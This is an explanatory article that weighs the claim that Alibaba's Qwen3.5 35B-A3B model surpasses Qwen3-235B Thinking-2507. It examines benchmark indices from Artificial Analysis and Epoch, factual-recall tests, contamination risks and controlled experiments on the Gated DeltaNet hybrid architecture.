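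The 35B model's score fell from 37.1 to 30 in version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*) and then to 19 in version 4.3.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)*), though the model itself hadn't changed. Comparing the 19 with Thinking-2507's April score of 29.5 would therefore wrongly suggest that the older model was far ahead.

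The matching figure for Thinking-2507 is 13, from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)*. That page includes AA-Briefcase v1.1, a test the company introduced with version 4.3.2, so the score probably comes from the same version. If so, the 35B model still led by about six points after the company removed or replaced the model's three best tests.

The 35B model's score of 19 is an estimate, so it isn't strong evidence for Alibaba's claim. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* labels it as an estimate, and the comparison page lists such scores as awaiting independent evaluation. Artificial Analysis has run the model on some of the tests in that version, including HLE (21 per cent) and a revised AA-LCR (72 per cent). The agent tests make up much of the score, and the estimate may depend on how the model did on the tests they replaced.

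### Epoch AI

Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks, including models released years apart. A plain average would unfairly lower the score of a model that happened to be tested on the hardest ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates the difficulty of each using models that were tested on several of them. The results come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and, for some older benchmarks, the developers. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and its researchers collaborated on it.

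The method is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has ability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *α*, the slope, determines how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that fit the known results, and publishes each model's *C* as its index score. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

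A one-point difference on this scale is small. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4 and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula, a model at 144 should score two percentage points higher than a model at 143 on the first benchmark and five points higher on the second.

Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* has the following results for the hosted version of the 35B model and for Thinking-2507.

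| Test | Thinking-2507 | 35B, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80% | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics contest) | 87% | 84% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 40% | 20% |
| DTBench (conceptual reasoning) | 80% | 83% |
| LMCA (conceptual reasoning) | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 9% | 20% |
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated business) | −$11 | $463 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 143 | 144 |

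Four of the seven gaps are three points or less. The 35B model did better at the puzzles and at running a simulated business, although its $463 was a poor result compared with the best model's $16,843. Thinking-2507 got twice as many facts right. Alibaba, Artificial Analysis and Epoch have each published GPQA Diamond results, and the 35B model leads in all three sets by two to six points. Because all three used the same questions, their agreement is stronger evidence against a lucky run than against a set of questions that happens to favor the 35B model.

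Epoch's index scores are also uncertain by several points. In an earlier calculation, Epoch AI put Thinking-2507 ahead, at 144.95 (90 per cent interval 141.9 to 151.9), with the hosted 35B model at 144.12 (140.9 to 149.4). The two intervals largely overlapped. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The 35B model's present one-point lead is therefore no evidence that it is better, and a real difference of a few points in either direction would fit the data.

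Which variant of the older model is tested matters more than the generation. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* gives Instruct-2507 a score of 138, six points below the hosted 35B model. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The index would therefore clearly support Alibaba's claim against Instruct-2507, but it shows a tie with Thinking-2507, the model in Alibaba's table.

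Epoch has a separate entry, also at 144, for one of the three downloadable models that Alibaba released on 24 February 2026. That model scored 83 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 70 per cent on the mock mathematics contest, where the hosted 35B model scored 14 points higher. Going by the release date, the entry could be for the 35B, 27B or 122B model, so its scores can't safely count as a second result for the 35B model.

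### Why one index shows a lead and the other a tie

Thinking-2507 does better relative to the whole Qwen3.5 generation on Epoch's mix of tests than on Artificial Analysis's, so the difference in scale doesn't explain the disagreement. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest open model of the new generation, scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the 35B model's 37.1 was about halfway between that and Thinking-2507's score. On Epoch's earlier calculation, the hosted version of the 397B model scored 147.0, only two points above Thinking-2507, and the 35B model scored below both.

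This is partly because of which tests Epoch's index includes. Epoch's published comparison of the two models has no results for τ²-Bench or IFBench, which raised the 35B model's score so much at Artificial Analysis. It does include SimpleQA Verified, on which the older model scored twice as high. Epoch also excludes tests that rank models by rating instead of scoring them from 0 to 1, such as GDPval-AA. Vending-Bench 2 is on Epoch's page for the model, but its results are in dollars, so it probably doesn't count towards the index either.

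In a weighted average, a lead of 36 points on one test adds its full share to the total, whatever happens on the others. Epoch instead assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and finds the number that best fits all of the model's results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 53 to 89 per cent would imply about nine more index points, while a fall from 40 to 20 per cent on another benchmark with the same slope would imply about five fewer. When results conflict like this, the estimate ends up somewhere between them. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. It warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index score and still be very capable in its field.

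The 35B model isn't that specialised, but its improvement over Thinking-2507 is uneven, and the two methods treat uneven improvement differently. Artificial Analysis's index comes closer to measuring what matters to a business that wants a model for office and support work. Epoch's comes closer to measuring whether the small model is more capable in general, which is what "surpasses" suggests to most readers, and it shows the two models tied.

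### Human votes and academic tests

Fixed tests reveal little about which model's answers people prefer. Arena, a public website, shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks them to vote, and calculates a rating for each model from the votes. Epoch lists a rating of 1238 for the hosted 35B model on Arena's coding questions but none for Thinking-2507, so these ratings can't show which of the two voters prefer. Models with equal scores on Epoch's index can differ in popularity. A Google DeepMind model from April 2026, which also scores 144 on the index, has a coding rating of 1364. By the usual formula, voters would prefer its answer to the 35B model's about two times in three.

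Academic researchers have also tested both models in Arabic. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the 35B model scored higher than Instruct-2507 on 10 of the 13 tests given to both, by as much as 36 points. Two of its three losses appear to be on programming, as in the English results.

Other results in the same study cast doubt on this apparently decisive win. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no post-training, beat Instruct-2507 on seven of the 13 tests and tied on one. The base version of the 35B model beat the finished version on eight. A model a fiftieth of the size of Instruct-2507, with no training in following instructions, is unlikely to be really better at half of these tasks. More likely, the way the tests prompt models or extract their answers suits base models and puts some finished ones at a disadvantage. The comparison also leaves out Thinking-2507,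 which is harder to beat than Instruct-2507.

### Contamination

Outside evaluators can run a test fairly and still get a misleading score if the questions were in the model's training data. Researchers reported in 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, had memorised problems from a well-known mathematics test. One of the models could often write out the rest of a problem word for word when given the first part. This is a reason to give less weight to old public tests, though it doesn't show that either of the models compared here had the same fault.

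A dispute over one of the 235B models is more directly relevant. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Alibaba reported a score of 41.8 per cent for Instruct-2507. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured 11 per cent, and Epoch uses that lower figure. Contamination is one possible explanation for such a large gap, since many of the puzzles are public. Alibaba may also have used different puzzles, or different instructions. (Dataconomy lists the 41.8 per cent under Thinking-2507, along with other scores that seem to belong to Instruct-2507. They include 51.8 on LiveCodeBench v6, where Thinking-2507's own card had 74.1.)

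The dispute doesn't count against the 35B model. An inflated score for an older model makes that model harder to beat, and Alibaba's table for the 35B model doesn't include ARC-AGI. If contamination was worse in Qwen3 than in Qwen3.5, public tests would understate the new model's lead. But the 35B model is newer, so contamination could just as well be worse in Qwen3.5, and the tests would then overstate its lead. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weights models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. Both models have open weights, so that tendency could inflate both scores without necessarily changing the gap.

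Even if no answers leaked, the 35B model's 89.2 on τ²-Bench Telecom may be partly due to Alibaba's heavy training on agent tasks. That training is useful if it carries over to other companies' systems and rules, but otherwise the score is misleading. Comparing the two models on the banking tasks that replaced the telecom ones would help show whether it carries over.

Private tests are the best defence against gaming, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40 to 45 per cent in version 4.3 of its index, partly to prevent gaming. The later scores of 19 and 13 would therefore be very valuable if both were measured. CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems, is too hard to separate the two models, since the 35B model solved about 1 per cent of them and Thinking-2507 none, according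 to Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)*.

Vision tests have a related weakness, because a model can answer a question about a familiar picture correctly without examining it. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), which tested both the 35B model and the 235B vision model, found that models tend to rely on memorized versions of famous images instead of the image provided. Alibaba's strongest results for the 35B model are in vision, and neither Artificial Analysis's index nor Epoch's comparison of the two text models tests that part of the claim.

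## Tests of factual knowledge

The 35B model's clearest loss to Thinking-2507 is on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions that models answer from memory. Epoch AI reports scores of 20 per cent for the hosted 35B model and 40 per cent for Thinking-2507. This loss is unsurprising because a smaller model has less room to store facts. But the 35B and 235B models score almost the same on two other tests of recall, and contamination may have inflated Thinking-2507's score on SimpleQA Verified.

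### SimpleQA Verified

The questions ask for details that few web pages mention. One asks for the day the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, and another for the drummer who opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. Reasoning is little help with these, and Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, who built the test, classed only 3.7 per cent of the questions as possibly needing it (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). They started with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. It had some wrong answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The team removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, checked the sources and dropped questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got right. None of those three is an Alibaba model, so the selection shouldn't favour either model compared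 here.

Epoch runs the test itself and scores each model by the share of questions it gets right. Some models decline to answer when they are unsure, which would lower their scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 once declined to answer 82 per cent of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch has told models in the prompt since August 2026 that wrong guesses are not penalised. Refusals then fell from 15 per cent of questions to under 1 per cent on average, and Epoch retired the scores it had measured without the new instruction. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the 35B model's low score. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the gap is only about 2 points.

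Contamination is harder to rule out. Epoch suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a larger model from the same generation as Thinking-2507, is contaminated on this test. It does not say the same of Thinking-2507, but OpenAI's original questions and answers were public before Alibaba released either model, and developers often reuse training data within a generation. If Thinking-2507 was trained on some of the answers, its score of 40 per cent would overstate its general factual knowledge.

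Alibaba's own results also suggest that the 235B model knows more, but only slightly. The 35B model trails it by less than two points in three of the four knowledge rows. (On SimpleVQA, the 35B model trails the 235B vision model, a separate model, by three points.) The four knowledge tests are multiple-choice exams, in which a model that reasons well can often eliminate wrong options without knowing the answer. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared open models of different ages, adjusting for size. Scores rose by about 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro and 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA (from just ten models). A small difference in academic exam scores is therefore weak evidence about what a model has memorised.

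### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis has its own test of recall, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), with questions closer to professional work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Unlike Epoch, Artificial Analysis tells the model that it is better to say it doesn't know than to give a wrong answer.

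A grading model sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The test has three measures:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A model with a hallucination rate of 90 per cent can therefore be wrong on fewer than 90 per cent of all questions. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that answers nothing scores zero.

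| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking-2507 | 22% | 90% | −48 |
| 35B | 20% | 82% | −48 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 30% | 88% | −32 |

The figures for Thinking-2507 and the 397B model are from Artificial Analysis in February 2026. The 35B model's accuracy and hallucination rate are from *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, a page by Doubleword, which sells access to the model and credits its figures to Artificial Analysis. The page lists 18 per cent for "non-hallucination", which implies a hallucination rate of 82 per cent. It describes the 18 per cent as the share of confident answers that are correct, but that can't be right, because a model that gets 20 per cent of all the questions right must get at least 20 per cent of the ones it attempts right.

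The 35B model's index of −48 comes from a later comparison by Artificial Analysis. The other two figures imply an index of about −46 (20 − 0.82 × 80). Rounding doesn't quite explain the difference, so the −48 probably comes from a different run.

Thinking-2507 leads on accuracy by about two points, or between one and three allowing for rounding. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points, so the lead is probably real. It is only a tenth of the lead on SimpleQA Verified. Some of that difference may come from the subjects, since SimpleQA Verified has many questions on art, sport and music, while AA-Omniscience covers professional fields. Contamination of SimpleQA Verified would also produce this pattern. Thinking-2507 can't have learned the AA-Omniscience answers from the test, because Artificial Analysis has published only 10 per cent of the questions, and did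 so after the model came out.

### Why recall should follow total parameters

A mixture of experts saves computation by leaving most of its parameters idle for any given token, but those parameters can still hold facts. Research that Bojie Li reviewed found that models store factual associations largely in the feed-forward part of each layer, which works somewhat like a lookup table. A pattern in the text, such as the name of a bridge, activates certain parameters, which make an associated answer, such as the year the bridge opened, more likely. In a mixture of experts, the experts are the feed-forward part. One expert may hold facts that matter for one token in a thousand, and the router needs to select it only for those tokens. Adding experts therefore makes room for more facts without increasing the computation per token.

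Reasoning depends more on how much computation the model can apply to each token, which extra experts don't increase. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Mixture of Parrots* that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning.

More recent surveys of finished models support the part about memorisation. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the body of water that a minor river in northern Russia flows into. Across 93 open models, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. Among the 41 that were mixtures of experts, total parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 per cent. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar trend in 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. A larger set of 28 models, which included mixtures of experts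 measured by their total parameters, followed the trend slightly less closely. The paper explains the trend by proposing that a network stores many facts in overlapping patterns, which interfere with each other less in a larger network.

Qwen3.5-27B provides a useful test of this idea because it uses nine times as many parameters per token as the 35B model but has fewer in total. It scores higher on three of Alibaba's four academic exams, but lower on SimpleVQA's factual questions about pictures (56.0 against 58.3) and on Li's questions (51.8 against 54.8). The differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

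### A tie on obscure facts

According to Li's trend, a model with 235 billion parameters should score 13 points higher than one with 35 billion, but the 235B model scored 54.7 per cent and the 35B model scored 54.8. The hosted version of the 35B model also scored 54.8, which suggests that Epoch's result for the hosted version applies to the downloadable one too.

| Qwen3 | Score | Qwen3.5 | Score |
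|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.2% | 9B | 44.1% |
| 32B | 46.6% | 27B | 51.8% |
| 30B-A3B | 44.8% | 35B-A3B | 54.8% |
| 235B-A22B | 54.7% | 122B-A10B | 61.3% |
| | | 397B-A17B | 64.7% |

All nine models answered in thinking mode. Recall mostly rises with size in both generations, but Qwen3.5 models score higher than Qwen3 models of similar size. The 35B model scored ten points higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its slightly larger size would account for only about one of those points. This gain is unusual, since Li found no clear improvement in recall over time at a fixed size across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026.

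Alibaba seems to have been catching up in how much its models know for their size. On Li's trend line, the 235B model knows about as much as a typical model with 83 billion parameters, and the 35B model about as much as one with 84 billion. Their sizes predict a 13-point gap, but the older model scored about seven points below its prediction and the newer one about six above. *Predictable Confabulations* also found that Qwen models recall less than their size predicts, and suggests training procedure or the choice of data as possible reasons. Both models are within the normal scatter around Li's line, which estimates the size of 90 per cent of models to within a factor of 3.2.

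Treating this result as a tie between the 35B model and Thinking-2507 has three problems. First, Li's table lists the 235B model without a release date in its name, which suggests that it is the April 2025 original. If so, the July update may have more factual knowledge than the model in the table.

Li also used Qwen3-235B to sort the questions. Li put a question in the fourth tier if Qwen3-235B got it right and Qwen3-32B got it wrong. Questions that Qwen3-235B missed went into harder tiers or were dropped from the test. This sorting raises Qwen3-235B's score in the fourth tier, where it led the 35B model by 72 per cent to 55, and lowers its score in the three hardest tiers. The net effect on its overall score is unclear.

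The last problem is that the test rewards guessing. In the hardest tier, the 35B model scored 15 per cent and the 235B model scored 2 per cent. The 35B model scored only 5 per cent in the tier before it, the reverse of what real knowledge would produce. Half the questions in the hardest tier ask for an obscure computer scientist's field and one piece of their work, and Li gives half marks for the field alone. A model that always names a plausible field will gain points that a more cautious one won't. Without that tier, the 235B model would lead by about 2.5 points, similar to its lead on AA-Omniscience.

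Together, the three tests suggest that Thinking-2507 has somewhat more factual knowledge than the 35B model. The difference is a few points at most on the two tests with less risk of contamination, so the twofold gap on SimpleQA Verified is probably not typical.

### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) tried to measure directly how much knowledge a model's parameters can store. They trained models on controlled sets of facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as the USA, capital and Washington D.C. With artificial facts, researchers know exactly how much information the training data contains and can calculate how much of it a model has learned.

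Allen-Zhu and Li measured the information in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, its founding year carries about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. They found that models could store 2 bits per parameter, even after quantization to 8 bits per parameter.

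At that rate, the 35B model can store 70 billion bits (8.75 gigabytes) and the 235B model 470 billion bits (58.75 gigabytes). In 2025, Morris and colleagues gave a higher estimate for GPT-style models, about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the limits to about 16 and 106 gigabytes. On either estimate, the larger model can store 6.7 times as much.

These figures are upper limits, and neither model is likely to be close to its limit. Even by the lower estimate, the 35B model could store almost 8 billion founding years. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The 35B model has five times that capacity, yet it fails most questions about minor museums and little-known researchers.

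One reason is that a model learns a fact only if it appears often enough in the training data. Bojie Li points out that thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge while only a few give its opening year. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The 35B model also has to use the same 35 billion parameters for 201 languages and dialects, images, programming and reasoning.

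Even if a larger model filled its extra capacity with facts, its test score wouldn't rise in proportion. A few facts appear very often on the web and a vast number appear rarely, so covering increasingly obscure facts takes much more storage at each step. This is why Li's scores rise by a roughly constant number of points with each tenfold increase in model size. A model can have nearly seven times the capacity of another and still score only a few points higher, particularly if its developer trained it on less suitable data.

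### Looking facts up instead

A model with a search tool can look up facts it hasn't memorised. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), Qwen reports that the 35B model scored 22.4 per cent without tools and 47.4 per cent with them. Search agents find a copy of the test with its answers online for only about 3 per cent of the questions, so this can't explain most of the 25-point gain.

Tools also reduced the advantage of size on this exam, cutting the 122B model's lead over the 35B model from 2.9 points to 0.1. The 35B model was still 2.8 points behind on BrowseComp, which involves finding hard-to-find facts on the web, and 3.4 behind on WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts. Thinking-2507 has no score with tools, so the exam can't show whether search would eliminate its lead in recall.

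A model also has to be good at using the tool. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B has more than three times as many parameters as the 35B model, but it improved by only 4 points on the same exam, from 14.9 to 19.0. The 35B model's large gain probably comes from Alibaba's work on agent tasks, and for many users it will matter more than slightly worse recall.

Web search doesn't help someone running the model offline, though, and offline use is one of the main attractions of a small open-weights model. A hospital or law firm might keep the model offline to protect confidential records. It could still give the model internal documents to search, but these wouldn't cover everything a user might ask. The score without tools is the relevant one for offline use. Both the 35B model and Thinking-2507 are unreliable on obscure facts, but Thinking-2507 needs much more memory.

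A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym or understand the context may search for the wrong thing. They support this with an example conversation rather than a measurement, so it's unclear how often the problem occurs.

A more serious problem arises when the model decides whether to search, because it may fail to detect that it needs to. On AA-Omniscience, the 35B model answered about 66 per cent of questions wrongly, although it was instructed to say when it didn't have the answer. Such errors can be hard for a user to spot. Bojie Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 per cent of questions about founding years but fewer than 1 per cent of questions about capitals, because almost any four-digit number looks like a plausible year.

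Thinking-2507 has the same fault to a slightly greater degree, with about 70 wrong answers per 100 questions, so this isn't a reason to prefer it. A test without tools also doesn't show how often either model would have searched if it could. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model's judgement can make it search before every factual answer, though this uses more tokens and takes longer.

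## Controlled experiments on the architecture

Alibaba gives a better architecture as one of three reasons for the 35B model's results. Testing that requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers train two models on the same text and change only the architecture. Researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere have run such experiments on the main parts of the 35B model's architecture. Their results suggest that the new architecture helps at most about as much as doubling a model's size, far less than the sevenfold difference in size between the two models. It is more certain that the new architecture makes models faster on long texts.

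### The two designs

Both models pass each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second consists of the experts, which process each token separately. The 235B model uses ordinary attention for the first part in all 94 layers.

The 35B model has 40 layers, arranged in ten blocks of four. In each block, three layers use Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, and the fourth uses gated attention, which is ordinary attention with one extra step. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern for the whole Qwen3.5 family. The figures below for the 235B model come from *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰*, a Korean-language review of the architecture that cites the official model card, and those for the 35B model come from the specification that AxionML reproduces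 with its quantized copy.

| | 235B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 94 | 40 |
| Layers with ordinary attention | 94 | 10 (with a gate) |
| Layers with Gated DeltaNet | 0 | 30 |
| Heads in each attention layer | 64 for queries, 4 for keys and values | 16 for queries, 2 for keys and values |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 256, plus 1 shared |
| Experts used for each token | 8 | 8, plus 1 shared |

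A head is one of several copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side in a layer, each with its own parameters.

### How Gated DeltaNet works

In ordinary attention, each head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label, the value is the content stored under it, and the query is a request for content. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one (softmax), and outputs the weighted sum of the values. This allows exact lookup, but the model has to store every key and value, and the number it must search grows with each token.

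Gated DeltaNet uses keys, values and queries too, but stores them in a grid of numbers whose size never changes. In the 35B model this memory matrix is 128 by 128 for each head. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the method, which does four things at each token:

1. It multiplies the whole matrix by a decay gate *α*, a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 clears the memory, which is useful when the text changes subject, and a value near 1 preserves it.
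2. It looks up the value already stored under the new token's key and removes a fraction *β* of it.
3. It stores the same fraction *β* of the new value under that key.
4. It multiplies the matrix by the token's query to produce the output.

If *S* is the matrix, *k* the key, *v* the value, *q* the query and *I* the identity matrix, the first three steps are

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − *β*ₜ *k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *β*ₜ *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

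and the output is *S*ₜ*q*ₜ. The model computes *α* and *β* afresh for each token. Keys have length one, so multiplying *vk*ᵀ by *k* gives back *v*, which is why the matrix can work as a memory.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the matrix holds the value (4, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 6) under the key (0, 1). Each value fills one column, so the rows of the matrix are [4 2] and [0 6]. The next token has the key (1, 0) again but a new value, (0, 4), as might happen when a program changes the value of a variable. Let *α* and *β* both be 0.5.

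| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Before the token | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |
| Halve everything (decay) | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Remove half of the old value under (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Add half of the new value under (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The query (1, 0) now returns the first column, (1, 2), which is halfway between the decayed old value (2, 0) and the new value (0, 4). The decay also halved the value under the other key, but the correction did not change it. If *α* and *β* had both been 1, the new value would have completely replaced the old one, and the value under the other key would not have changed. The earliest forms of linear attention, which had neither gate nor correction, would have added the new value to the old one to give (4, 4), and no query could have recovered either one.

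The example also shows the method's weakness. Querying the key (0.6, 0.8) returns (1.4, 3.6), a blend of the two stored values, even though nothing was stored under that key. A two-by-two matrix can keep only two keys fully separate, and a 128-by-128 matrix only 128. A long document contains far more than 128 things worth looking up, so some of them interfere with each other.

### Why some ordinary attention remains

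Yang and colleagues measured this weakness by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using the same data and settings for each. A model with only Gated DeltaNet averaged 55.3 per cent on eight tests that mostly measure common sense, while a Transformer, the standard design in which every layer uses attention, averaged 52.3. On six tests of finding information in a given text, the Gated DeltaNet model averaged 30.6 and the Transformer 37.0.

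A hybrid that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over the latest 2,000 or so tokens did better than both, scoring 56.4 on the first set and 39.0 on the second. This result supports mixing the two kinds of layer. However, the retrieval texts fit within the attention window, so the hybrid could look up anything in them exactly, and the experiment doesn't show how well a hybrid performs on longer texts. The experiment was also very small by current standards, as Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 360 times as many tokens.

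Combining attention with recurrent layers (those with a running memory) also has a theoretical basis. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes attention as suited to accurate lookup and recurrent layers as suited to tracking something that changes. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with artificial programs. Each program stored a list of zeros and ones and shuffled some pointers into the list, and the models had to identify the digit one of the pointers ended up at. Hybrids solved even the longest programs almost perfectly, while Transformers and pure Gated DeltaNet models got worse as the programs grew.

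This result doesn't apply to the 35B model, because the hybrids that succeeded used a variant of Gated DeltaNet that Qwen3.5 lacks. In the formula above, the correction multiplies the old value by 1 − *β*, which is always between 0 and 1. The variant doubles *β*, so the factor can go down to −1, which lets the memory swap two items. Without the doubling, the hybrid scored 57 per cent on the longest programs, where guessing would score 50. On ordinary text the doubling made almost no difference, so any gain from hybrids there probably comes from something else.

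The three-to-one ratio of linear layers to attention layers has good support. Merrill and colleagues compared designs at seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, they measured a prediction error of 0.669 bits per byte (lower is better) with one attention layer in four, 0.674 with one in two, 0.675 with one in eight, and 0.682 with attention throughout. Mixing the two types of layer mattered more than the exact ratio. Other developers have chosen similar ratios. For example, Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 attention layers, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models.

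### What the output gate adds

The ten remaining attention layers differ from those in the 235B model by having an output gate. It multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token:

gated output = output × *σ*(*XW*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*X* represents the current token and *W* is a set of learned parameters.

The gate solves a problem with softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of the weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) found that the first token received an average of 46.7 per cent of the attention without the gate and 4.8 per cent with it, because the gate could reduce a head's output to almost nothing when that output wasn't useful.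 The gate also adds a non-linear step between two linear ones, which would otherwise be equivalent to a single, simpler step.

Most of the team worked at Qwen, so this is Alibaba's own evidence, but the experiment was well controlled. The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion total and 2.54 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens. They reported perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 6 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

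| Change to the model | Parameters added | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| Four more experts per layer | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| Gate with one factor per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Gate with a factor for every number | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 |

The gate in the last row, the kind Qwen3.5 uses, helped much more than using the same number of parameters for extra heads. This is a small example of better design helping more than greater size.

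The advantage may shrink with longer training. In dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate reduced perplexity by 1.3 per cent after 400 billion tokens and by 0.8 per cent after 3.5 trillion, while the gain on MMLU fell from 0.9 points to 0.5. The gate also made training more stable. In a deeper version of the model, training at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) broke down without the gate but succeeded with it, giving the best result of that group. A comparison at fixed settings may therefore understate the gate's benefit to a developer who can use it to train faster.

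### Hybrids against ordinary attention

The experiment closest in scale to the 35B model came from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three mixture-of-experts models with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first had full attention in every layer. The second used Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four, as the 35B model does. The third used Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's improved version of Gated DeltaNet, with a separate decay gate for each dimension of the key instead of one for the whole matrix. The averages below are calculated from the scores in *Kimi Linear*.

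| Tests | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tests after initial training | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| 12 tests after training on example answers | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| 8 tests on long texts | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid performed about as well as full attention. It scored higher on eight of the first 14 tests and lower on six, and was a point behind on long texts. Moonshot had a reason to favour its own method over Gated DeltaNet, but little reason to make Gated DeltaNet look worse against full attention. This result is therefore fairly good evidence that replacing three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet has almost no effect on the quality of a model of this kind.

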